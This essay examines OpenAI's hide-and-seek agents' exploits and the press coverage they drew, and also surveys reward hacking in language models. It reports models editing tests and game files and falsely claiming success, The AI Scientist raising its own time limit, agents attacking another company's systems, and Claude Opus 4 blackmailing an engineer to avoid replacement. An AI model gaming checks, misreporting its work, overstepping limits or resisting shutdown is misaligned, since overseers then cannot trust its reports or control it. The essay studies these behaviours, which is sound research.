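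The evidence on whether people can steer an open-ended process is mixed. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that breeders turned wolves into friendly dogs, and that another breeding programme produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But when Australians released cane toads to control a pest, the toads caused ecological havoc and didn't affect the pest. Ecoffet and colleagues propose studying the question in simulations where little is at stake. Researchers could run a search for a while, then split it into copies with different random seeds and see how far the copies diverge. They could also look for as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations because they think the field is too young for them.

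Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper in Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #115*, agreed that these were reasonable problems but doubted that they were special to open-ended search. Shah expected the safety work to be much like that for powerful AI built by ordinary reinforcement learning, differing in difficulty but not in kind. Shah was most interested in the proposal to study how an environment shapes the agents trained in it, for example what kind of environment produces agents that avoid risk. Hide-and-seek offers some evidence that this could work, since the agents went through fewer stages when the arenas were more uniform.

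*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues the opposite, that alignment in open-ended systems is a distinct problem. Ordinary alignment research assumes an explicit objective written by people, whereas the goals of an open-ended system can change throughout its life. Guidance that worked earlier may stop working, so designers have to keep updating it. Hide-and-seek can't settle this dispute, because its reward rule stayed fixed during training. Its designers used the usual fixes for exploits, such as walls and penalties, which fits Shah's view. But the agents kept replacing their strategies, so designers may need to revise a restriction even when the objective never changes.

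### Whose intention counts

Designers rarely work out their intentions in full beforehand, so those intentions rarely settle whether an exploit was a failure or good play. Lehman and colleagues describe a program that designed a lens system twice as good as the best known solutions. It met every formal requirement, but one lens was more than 20 metres thick. Nobody had ruled that out because no expert would have thought of it. Lehman and colleagues add that absurd results like this can push people to state more clearly what they want.

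A fairer test is whether the designers would have accepted the behaviour if someone had described it to them before training. The lens designers would have rejected their result at once. OpenAI's team would almost certainly have rejected ramps that slide through walls and hiders that run away forever, because both defeat the purpose of the arena. The team would probably have accepted hiders that wall in the seekers, although it had hoped for something else.

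It isn't clear whether box surfing was a failure or good play, because OpenAI's researchers were excited by it and also called it unwanted. Someone training a robot to handle real boxes would have to count it as a failure, since the robot would learn a move that doesn't work outside the simulation, but it could be the experiment's best result for a researcher studying how rivals drive each other to new tactics.

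## Whether simulator exploits say anything about deployed AI

Sceptics can argue that the hide-and-seek agents' exploits are irrelevant to AI that people use, because they relied on simulator bugs that the real world does not have. A robot that climbed onto a real box and tried to drive it across a room, for example, would go nowhere. Sceptics can add that such crude tricks are easy to see, so developers will fix them before release.

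An agent that relies on a simulator's mistakes will often be incompetent outside it rather than dangerous. An experiment with the video game *Doom*, which Dharna and colleagues include in their collection, supports this. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. The agent learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from shooting and made fireballs go out as they were forming. The real game doesn't work like that, and they warned that such a strategy would fail there.

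Rudner and Toner, whose 2021 briefing for policymakers mentions the box surfing, write that the simplest problems, such as a simulated robot exploiting a bug, usually become obvious well before anyone deploys the system. Engineers have to deal with these problems, but Rudner and Toner consider them "less relevant for high-level decision-makers". They worry more about faults that emerge slowly or only at large scale. One of their examples is an Amazon tool that learned to rate job applicants from the résumés of people the company had already hired. It gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain", and the engineers took several months to discover this.

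Their reassurance depended on how people used AI in 2021. Most systems then did narrow, well-defined jobs such as detecting credit card fraud, where a fault would probably do limited damage. Rudner and Toner expected specification problems to "begin to bite" once more advanced systems took on complex tasks in complex environments.

### The false assumption behind the bug

Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind raise the objection about simulator bugs themselves, and reply that the underlying problem is the designer's false assumption, not the bug. In one of their examples, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because its designer had wrongly assumed something about the simulator's physics. The designer of a real traffic management system could make a similar mistake by assuming that the routing software has no bugs or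 security holes that a clever enough agent might discover. Designers rarely write such assumptions down because they usually haven't noticed making them. OpenAI's designers probably didn't notice that one of their rules let agents push themselves along in mid-air.

The traffic system is hypothetical, but Dharna and colleagues describe a real case from a fusion reactor at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne. The reactor uses magnetic coils to hold plasma, an extremely hot gas, in place. Martin Riedmiller and other researchers used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to control the coils, and it kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the centre's physicists had thought impossible. But it did this partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Human engineers knew not to use the coils this way, but nobody had built that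 knowledge into the task. The physicists feared the reactor would eventually break and asked the team not to do it again. The team removed those coils from the network's control and retrained it.

The reactor case closely parallels box surfing. In both cases the designers left an action available because they did not expect anyone to use it that way, and the agents learned to use it during training. The reactor was real, so the problem arose without any simulator bug. The case also partly supports the sceptics, since experts noticed the problem quickly and fixed it easily, although they noticed it only after the reactor had been under the strain.

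People can also watch an exploit without recognizing it. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp a ball using the judgements of people who watched it on a screen. It learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping from that angle. OpenAI's researchers could spot box surfing by watching the games because the agents' reward didn't depend on how the games looked to a person. Many current AI systems learn partly from people's ratings, so their training partly rewards what looks good to raters.

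### When the environment is ordinary software

The distinction between a simulator and the real world mostly doesn't apply to an AI system that writes and runs code. The system works with real files on a real computer, and developers often judge its work with automated tests, which, like simulators, are software and have mistakes.

Malmqvist's *Winning at All Cost* (2025) describes language models that played tic-tac-toe with access to the game's files. Their opponent used a module that played perfectly, so the models could not win within the rules. The most common exploit was editing the file that stored the board, for example by removing the opponent's pieces or taking an extra turn. Less often, models tried to rewrite the rule for winning. Some, especially OpenAI's o3-mini, tried to replace the opponent with a weaker one. The hide-and-seek agents could only move, turn, grab and lock, so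 pushing a ramp through a wall was about as close as they could get to changing the game.

A similar exploit appeared in The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. Its developers allowed two hours for each run, but when one experiment took too long, the system raised the limit to four hours instead of making the code faster. In another run, it edited a program to start itself, and the program kept launching new copies until it crashed. The developers told Dharna and colleagues that such attempts were easy to spot and patch at the time, but wondered what a more devious agent might try.

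### How often language models exploit a flaw

Such stories, like the older lists of exploits, don't show how often the behaviour happens. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, measured the rate of specification gaming in eight settings.

| Setting | Task | What counted as gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry | Summarise three articles, one of which is an empty file | Inventing a summary for the empty file |
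| Coding (an easy and a hard version) | Write a program that passes a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong answer | Passing every test, including the wrong one |
| Sales | Record the day's valid sales, which are too few to meet a quota | Meeting the quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Customer service | Help a customer, then share a link for rating the service | Leaving out the link more often with rude customers than with friendly ones |
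| Email assistant | Decide which emails the user should read | Hiding an email that recommends a rival assistant |
| Multiple choice, known score | Answer a question after learning that a particular wrong answer scores best | Giving the wrong answer |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choose between a good action and a bad one that earns more reward | Choosing the bad one |

In the data-entry setting, the checking program accepted any summary of 200 to 500 characters. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the checking program and made up a summary that would pass.

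Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4. Every model gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least often. These companies have since released newer models.

Every setting contains a deliberate flaw, so the results show how often a model uses an available exploit, not how often exploits arise in ordinary work. The email and customer-service scores may also be slightly too high. Each is the difference between two rates, with negative differences counted as zero, so chance variation will raise the average score above zero even for a model that treats both cases alike.

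The study's clearest finding is that language models gamed their tasks more often after reinforcement learning, the method that also trained the hide-and-seek agents. Many language models first learn from large amounts of text, then learn to reason at length before answering through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and coding. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models from before and after this second stage. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. A 170% increase would take a model from gaming 10% of its tasks to 27%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings, to about four times the original, and by 43% in the others.

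Some of this increase may come from greater ability. The untrained models had more trouble making progress in the complicated settings, and a model can't exploit the checking program if it never reaches it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also couldn't see the training data of the leading companies' models, so they don't know whether training had rewarded similar exploits or had taught a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

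More reasoning had a weaker effect. All six models tested at both levels gamed their tasks more with a high reasoning budget than with a low one, but for three of them the margins of error overlapped. Each model had at least one setting where more reasoning led to less gaming. The two Claude models' gaming rates were highest, or tied for highest, with no reasoning.

The researchers then tried two remedies. They first gave models an alternative to gaming the task, such as permission to skip it if it was impossible. In the data-entry setting, this cut gaming to below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%, but it worked less well in the coding settings. They also told models not to use the particular exploit, which nearly eliminated gaming in the sales setting but reduced it less in coding. The researchers expect such instructions to help less in real use, because developers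 would have to know every possible exploit in advance.

### Rates in coding work

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported exploits in software and AI research tasks in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Models changed the tests or the scoring code, or found an existing solution to copy. METR had tried the tasks on people and language models beforehand to make them hard to cheat on, but it still missed some exploits.

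*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints METR's results for different wordings of a prompt. With the original wording, the model exploited the task in 80% of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and "Please do not reward hack" lowered it to 70%. Asking the model to use only methods that the designer probably intended raised it to 95%. All the figures are multiples of five, which would fit about 20 attempts per wording, so the differences may be due to chance. Even so, no wording brought the rate below 70%.

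Rogero also reports an audit by Cursor, which makes coding tools. An AI auditor reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a set of software problems and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. As with box surfing, whether this is a failure depends on the purpose. It is sensible for a programmer to look up a known fix, but a test of problem-solving doesn't measure that ability if the model looks up the answers. Similarly, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat so often that METR could not confidently assess its abilities.

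These figures come from tests, which give a model an obvious score to maximise. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 sessions of real coding work. In around 2% of them, the AI severely misrepresented its success, and it seriously weakened or avoided checks on its work at about the same rate. For example, some agents added code to a project's main version without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved it. A rate of 2% is high for misbehaviour this serious. Not all of it is specification gaming, but it occurred in deployed systems, and testing before release had not removed it.

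Researchers disagree about whether more capable models exploit flaws more often. Rogero lists two studies that found they generally do, though each found an exception in one company's models, and a third that found the opposite. Some models that behave well on standard tasks start exploiting flaws when the tasks get harder, so low rates of exploitation on easy tasks are weak evidence about difficult ones.

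In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked another company's systems during an evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored rather than stealing the answers.

### What carries over from hide-and-seek

Dharna and colleagues list the 2019 agents' box surfing alongside exploits by language models, and they argue that the newer systems "supercharge" the old failures. They find that the knowledge a model gains from human writing can help it discover more exploits, though people might have hoped it would give the model the common sense to avoid them.

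One example comes from NetHack, a game set in a dungeon full of monsters. Researchers rewarded an agent for exploring, using a language model's judgments of what looked like progress, and set it the task of finding a character called the Oracle several levels down. The scoring program recorded success 40% of the time, but the agent had stayed on the first level, eaten a mould that causes hallucinations, and waited until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms tested in the same environment had not found this trick. The researchers suspect that the language model's guidance led the agent to explore more deeply and so find rarer parts of the game. In hide-and-seek, box surfing likewise appeared only after a very long search.

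A thorough search for a high score finds things that designers overlooked, in real machines and ordinary software as well as in simulators. But the 2019 agents differ from current models in what they could know. They were small networks with no language, and they received positions, speeds and distances. Nothing they sensed described what OpenAI wanted, so a seeker on a box could not have known that surfing was unwanted.

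Current models can often say that an action is unwanted. A forum post introducing METR's 2025 findings contrasts these models' exploits with "the reward hacks of yesteryear" because, according to the post, the models know they are being deceptive. Bowen Baker, who led the hide-and-seek paper, was also the first author of a 2025 OpenAI paper about models that write out their reasoning. In one passage Rogero quotes from it, a model notes that the tests check only a program's final result, plans to skip the actual work, and writes "Let's hack." This is much closer to cheating than anything a hider did. But written reasoning is not always so clear. In another study Rogero cites, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, and the models often presented the exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

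Learning to exploit one task also seems to affect behavior on other tasks more in language models than in the hide-and-seek agents. Hide-and-seek training gave agents little advantage on new tasks, even at building a shelter, and there is no sign that learning to surf changed anything else a seeker did. The language models in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' four pairs had trained largely on mathematics and code, but they also gamed the non-coding tasks more often afterwards. Rogero reports a more worrying result from Anthropic, in which models that learned to exploit their training tasks became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research.

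Anthropic reduced this spread by telling the model during training that exploiting the task was acceptable, so that a model that did so was following instructions instead of breaking them. Researchers don't fully understand why this works, and later work has found gaps in the method. OpenAI's team could not have used it on the hide-and-seek agents in 2019, because it could change the walls, the rules and the reward but had no way to give the agents instructions.

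## What audiences took away and how the presentation shaped it

Few people who wrote about the hide-and-seek agents in 2019 saw them as a warning about AI. Most headline writers praised the agents for learning or inventing something. Commenters joked about killer robots, argued over whether the agents were intelligent, or drifted to other subjects. Even a specialist newsletter on alignment listed the work under reinforcement learning. OpenAI probably influenced these reactions, because it chose how the agents looked, when its readers reached the exploits, and what the exploits were called.

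### What viewers saw

In the simulation the agents are plain spheres, but in the videos they are small blue and red characters. Quanta Magazine describes them as jelly monsters with oversized heads, wide smiles and bright eyes. It reports that the programmers wanted the agents to be easy to observe and to match the playful spirit of the game. A face makes the game easier to follow, whether or not it smiles, because an agent sees only what is in front of it and a viewer can't tell which way a plain sphere is facing.

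Writers responded warmly to the characters. Quanta compared the untrained agents to confused toddlers and called them "adorable bumblers". *AI Learns to Play Hide-and-Seek, Shows Path to ‘Intelligent Agents’*, an article on the pop-culture site Nerdist, called them "super cute".

OpenAI put a good deal of work into the release. It credits four people with the video, including Glenn Powell, one of the paper's authors, and names a separate editor, designer and cover artist. Leroy (2020) used the video in a 41-slide lecture, *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Interaction*, linking to it on the second slide under the heading "Teaser", before explaining any reinforcement learning.

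OpenAI begins its blog post by presenting the six strategies as a contest, with each strategy a response to the other team's last move. Three technical sections follow, on the training method, the comparison with curiosity-driven agents and the transfer tests. The four clips of exploits come last, under the heading "Surprising behaviors". A reader who stopped after the contest would have seen box surfing presented as a winning move and would not have learned about the vanishing ramps or the flying seekers.

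### Three descriptions of the same exploits

"Surprising" is a mild word for these behaviours, since it means only that the researchers did not expect them, and a surprise can be welcome. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, by the same researchers, calls the exploits "unwanted behaviors", which is a judgement on the behaviour itself. OpenAI's blog post acknowledged the problem but treated the exploits as a lesson in building environments.

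The paper describes the exploits with more restraint than the blog post does, but it is no more restrained about the future. The researchers hoped that competition in richer worlds could give agents an unbounded number of useful skills. Much of the most ambitious language in the press came directly from them.

On Twitter, OpenAI took a third approach and presented the exploits as the climax of the story. Its announcement on 17 September 2019, which The Sociable reproduced, ends with the agents "using tools in the environment to break our simulated physics". OpenAI also tweeted the clip of a seeker launching itself from a ramp.

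The tweets seem to have affected what some outlets covered. The Sociable and Tech Monitor, a business technology site, both embedded the launching clip and mentioned launching in their articles. The Sociable's opening sentence describes the agents as breaking the simulated laws of physics, much as OpenAI's announcement did. DeepLearning.AI's article, *Ready or Not*, also describes the agents as "hacking the game world's physics", but its only example is box surfing, which did not require an error in the physics.

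Some people treated the blog post as the paper. The link to "the paper" in the description of Zsolnai-Fehér's Two Minute Papers video leads to the blog post. A commenter on the discussion site Slashdot was impressed to find animations and timelines in the "paper", which suggests that they were also looking at the blog post. Anyone who read only the blog post would have learned that the exploits were surprising, but not that the researchers had called them unwanted.

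Of twelve articles and summaries, seven mentioned box surfing, five mentioned the removal of ramps and three mentioned launching. Only Packt Hub, which reprinted all of OpenAI's captions, mentioned endless running. Three mentioned none of these four exploits. Box surfing had an advantage because it was also one of the six stages of the contest, so writers describing those stages could include an exploit without reading to the end of the post.

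### A count of headlines and comments

The headlines show more directly which reading writers chose to put first. The table gives a hand count of 15 headlines, including the title of one video, and 63 comments by readers. The comments come from three places:

- Slashdot's *AI Learned To Use Tools After Nearly 500 Million Games* has a thread of 71 comments, and its archived page displays 50 of them.
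- Packt Hub quotes three comments from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.
- Hackaday's post from January 2021 has ten comments.

Each headline or comment counts once. If it fits two readings, it goes under the one that takes up more of its words.

| Reading | What puts a headline or comment here | Headlines | Slashdot | Hacker News | Hackaday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | Credits the agents or the method with skill, invention or intelligence | 9 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
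| Glitch | Describes cheating, breaking the game or using a bug | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misalignment | Raises the problem that a successful result may not be what people want | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Science fiction | Invokes killer machines, robot successors or simulated worlds | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Dismissal | Denies that the result matters or that such programs are intelligent | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| None of these | Fits no reading, or is about something else | 4 | 25 | 0 | 9 |
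| Total | | 15 | 50 | 3 | 10 |

Headlines that emphasised creativity were clearly the most common, with nine examples. Quanta Magazine referred to inventing tools, Nerdist to intelligent agents and Slashdot to learning to use tools. Synced suggested a path to humanlike intelligence, and VentureBeat emphasised teamwork. Dorn's *Virtual Artificial Intelligent Agents Use Previously Unknown Strategies* stressed that the strategies were new. The nine also include Doyle's article on the agents' new strategies and an article in the online magazine Inverse.

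The ninth headline, on the World Economic Forum's site, praises the agents as clever and adds that they "break the rules". Counting it as a glitch headline would make the tally eight to three instead of nine to two.

The two headlines about glitches are Engadget's, about bots that cheat, and the title of Zsolnai-Fehér's video, about AI that breaks the game. Both are memorable, and the video may have reached more people than several of the articles combined, so counting every headline equally could understate how widely the glitch interpretation spread.

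Four headlines, from Packt Hub, TechTalks, DeepLearning.AI and KDnuggets, give no clear reading. The one from KDnuggets, a data-science site, comes closest to misalignment. Its article is listed as *OpenAI Tried to Train AI Agents to Play Hide-And-Seek* (2019), but the full headline continues "but Instead They Were Shocked by What They Learned", which suggests that the training went off course. The agents did learn hide-and-seek, however, and Baker, who led the work, described being surprised and excited, not shocked. The article also explains the evolutionary arms race with approval.

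None of the 15 headlines presents the exploits as a safety problem. The Sociable came closest in the body of its article, which claims that researchers can neither predict nor control what AI does and describes a scenario in which an unpredictable AI fights a war. The article doesn't explain how a seeker on a box supports that claim, so readers don't learn why AI would be unpredictable.

### What readers argued about

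Slashdot's summary of the research mentioned tool use and collaboration but none of the exploits. Readers who didn't follow the links would not have learned about them, which is probably why no comment in the thread described them as glitches. One commenter who had looked at OpenAI's material mentioned agents running away and climbing on things, but only as interesting strategies.

Half of the displayed comments fit none of the readings. Some are jokes, such as one that misreads "AI" as the name Al and a reply that says Al is the singer Paul Simon. Another commenter, apparently unable to reach OpenAI by email or telephone, asked whether the company was legitimate.

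The largest group with a clear view was dismissive. One commenter thought 500 million games sounded more like brute-force search than intelligence, and another credited the results to a "random walk". The first reply rightly objected that a system which keeps getting better isn't doing brute-force search, which means working through possibilities without learning which are promising. The criticism fits one part of the process, since the agents first came across new tactics by chance. Other defenders pointed out that humans had needed 100,000 years or more, or told the sceptic to watch the video.

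A more careful reply compared the agents to bees, which don't plan their visits to flowers but have instincts that can handle many different situations. The commenter wrongly guessed that OpenAI had evolved its agents with a genetic algorithm. But the comparison with instinct is reasonable, because the agents' building skills helped them little outside the game.

The longest argument ran to 11 comments and began when someone said they wouldn't call a machine intelligent until it could enjoy a game. One reply was that an intelligent thing need not think like a human, and another was that surgeons are presumably serious while they operate. A third commenter argued that fun is only the brain's reward system at work and that training a neural network is no different. On this view, the agents were having fun, but people couldn't see it because nobody had given the agents a reason to develop facial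 expressions.

OpenAI's artists gave the agents facial expressions, so a viewer of the video sees a smiling seeker ride a box into a fort. The artists drew the smile, and it is not evidence that the agent feels anything. The argument that the agents enjoyed themselves also assumes that adjusting a network to earn more reward comes with a feeling. Whether it ever could is an open question, and the hide-and-seek results don't help to answer it.

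The science-fiction jokes were mostly about hunting. Two commenters saw the beginnings of Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Another listed seven films, from *Metropolis* to *Short Circuit*, and begged researchers not to teach AI to hunt and kill. Someone corrected this to "hunt and find". Another commenter predicted that the agents would learn to kill each other with their tools.

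These jokes express a different fear from misalignment. OpenAI had trained the seekers to find hiders, so a Skynet that grew out of better seeking would be a machine too good at its assigned task. Safety researchers who cite the exploits worry instead that machines will find unintended ways to earn reward, even at a harmless task.

Only one comment in the thread raises this problem, and it doesn't mention the exploits. In a discussion of medical uses, someone had objected that nobody wants a robot surgeon to try random things on a patient. Kjella, a regular commenter, suggested letting an AI develop its own procedure in a simulation of, for example, a clogged heart. People would then have to work out whether "the model is flawed or the AI has actually found a better way".

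This question also separates the exploits from the agents' other surprises. The ramps vanished because the simulated physics was flawed, but walling in the seekers would also work in the real world. OpenAI's researchers could judge such cases by eye because people know how walls and boxes behave. A surgeon would find it much harder to judge an unfamiliar procedure this way, and a mistake could kill someone.

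The three comments from Hacker News are far more enthusiastic. One commenter compares the videos to *Portal*, a game in which a computer puts a person through a series of test rooms. Another is reminded of *The Matrix*, a film about people who live in a simulation without knowing it, and wonders whether something intelligent might evolve in such a world. The third suggests using physical robots next. But Packt Hub chose these comments to show that readers appreciated the research, so they are a poor guide to the rest of the discussion.

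On Hackaday, five of the ten comments were about whether an experiment from 2019 still counted as news. In the only science-fiction comment, the agents escape from their software, go mad when they discover who made them, and come after humanity. This story is closer to the exploits than the Skynet jokes are, because it starts with agents escaping an environment their makers built.

A video that emphasised glitches could still leave people impressed by the learning. Net Literacy (2020), which publishes a selective list of AI resources, recommended Zsolnai-Fehér's video as a record of two agents forcing each other to adapt. Net Literacy called the results "magnificent and weird" and mentioned neither bugs nor safety.

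### Errors in the coverage

Some of what readers learned was wrong. The subtitle of Benson's article in Inverse says that the agents' learning took "only" 4,000 games over five days. The article gives the correct total of nearly 500 million and explains that about 4,000 games were running at once. The subtitle understates the number of games by a factor of more than 100,000. After 4,000 games, the agents would still have been moving almost at random.

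TechCrunch called the game environment "Polyworld", and the World Economic Forum repeated the name when it republished the article. Polyworld is a separate artificial-life simulation from 1994. The mistake doesn't change what readers would conclude about the agents, but anyone who searched for the name would have found the wrong project.

Errors about the rules matter more. According to *Ready or Not*, hiders scored if they finished a game without being seen. Both this and Quanta's account of the seekers' penalty wrongly describe a reward given at every step as one given once per game. Readers of either article would have struggled to understand why a seeker gained so much from getting into a fort early.

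*Ready or Not* also describes the hiders' final defence, locking up every spare object, as unbeatable. The defence only partly worked, so this description makes the contest's ending seem more conclusive than it was.

Other mistakes were small. Quanta and Inverse both said agents could move walls, perhaps because the long boxes look like walls in the videos. Engadget put the hiders' ramp defence at about 85 million games instead of 110 million, apparently because it mistook some of the numbers of games between stages for running totals. Tech Monitor called the two teams "finders" and "seekers" instead of hiders and seekers.

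Writers also disagreed about what kind of organization OpenAI was. Nerdist called it a non-profit, while Slashdot's summary called it a for-profit lab. Inverse published a correction saying that a non-profit's board governed the company, but the company was not a non-profit.

Most of these errors would not have changed how anyone interpreted the exploits. Leaving the exploits out probably had a larger effect, because readers who never heard about a behaviour could not decide whether it was clever, funny or worrying.

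### How far the count can be trusted

The 15 headlines are not a random sample of the coverage. Baker's website listed eight outlets that had reported the work, but the count includes headlines from only three of them (TechCrunch, VentureBeat and Synced). It omits those from the *Financial Times*, Vox and New Scientist, among others. A headline is also a poor guide to an article. Engadget's piece on cheating bots, for example, ends hopefully.

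The comments are even less representative. Slashdot commenters are self-selected, and most readers of any site never comment. A few people can also fill a thread by replying to each other, as in the argument about fun. Some comments could go in another row of the table. The commenter who wrote about bees, for instance, credits the agents with a kind of intelligence but denies that they understand anything.

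A video's view count would show how often people had played it but not what they thought of it, since someone who laughed at the surfing and someone who found it alarming would each add one view.

The count also cannot show that OpenAI's presentation caused the reactions. People might have admired the agents just as much if they had looked like spheres. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning viewers to see the same clips with either smiling characters or plain spheres. Half of each group would read the caption "surprising behaviours" and the other half "unwanted behaviours". If the caption changed how many viewers thought the exploits mattered for safety, OpenAI's choice of words would have made a difference.

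A 2025 Slashdot story, *When AI Thinks It Will Lose, It Sometimes Cheats, Study Finds*, gives a rough idea of what happens when coverage leads with the misbehaviour. It covered research on language models playing chess against Stockfish, a much stronger program. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack its opponent in 37% of matches and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek R1 tried to cheat in 11% without any prompting. The headline used the word "cheats", and the first sentence of the summary described the models as deceptive.

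That story drew 149 comments, about twice as many as the hide-and-seek story. The difference may have little to do with presentation, because by 2025 many Slashdot readers were using language models themselves. But the 2025 readers could not miss the exploit, as readers in 2019 could.

### A demonstration meant to persuade

Anthropic went further in a 2025 test of its model Claude Opus 4. According to Fortune (2025), the testers invented a situation in which engineers were about to shut the model down and replace it, and the model had information that one engineer was having an affair. The testers left it only two real options: accept replacement or try blackmail. In most of these scenarios, it threatened to reveal the affair.

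Fortune called the test fictional and highly contrived. Anthropic reported that the model generally preferred ethical ways of preserving itself, but sometimes took extremely harmful actions when no ethical ones were available. The scenario deliberately removed the ethical options, so the high rate of blackmail doesn't show how often the model would threaten anyone in ordinary use.

A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about misalignment. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, posted the remark. It is one team member's account and gives no evidence that the exercise changed any policymaker's mind.

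The exploits emerged during an experiment about tool use, and OpenAI put them at the end of a cheerful story about learning that wasn't designed to alarm anyone. A policymaker could watch a seeker surf across the arena and see no reason to worry, because nobody in the video was at risk. An AI model's blackmail threat needs much less explanation, since blackmail has a human victim and the model that made the threat was a commercial product.

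Hide-and-seek is in one way better evidence than the blackmail test, though, because OpenAI's researchers did not set up the arena to produce an exploit and the agents had many other ways to play. The results therefore show that training can produce unwanted behaviour when nobody is trying to elicit it. The blackmail test shows what a much more capable model would do when its testers had closed off the better options. Someone who learns that the testers also wanted a vivid story for policymakers may suspect that they chose the scenario for its effect. It would be hard to maintain that suspicion about the hide-and-seek exploits, which OpenAI published while showing off what its agents had learned.
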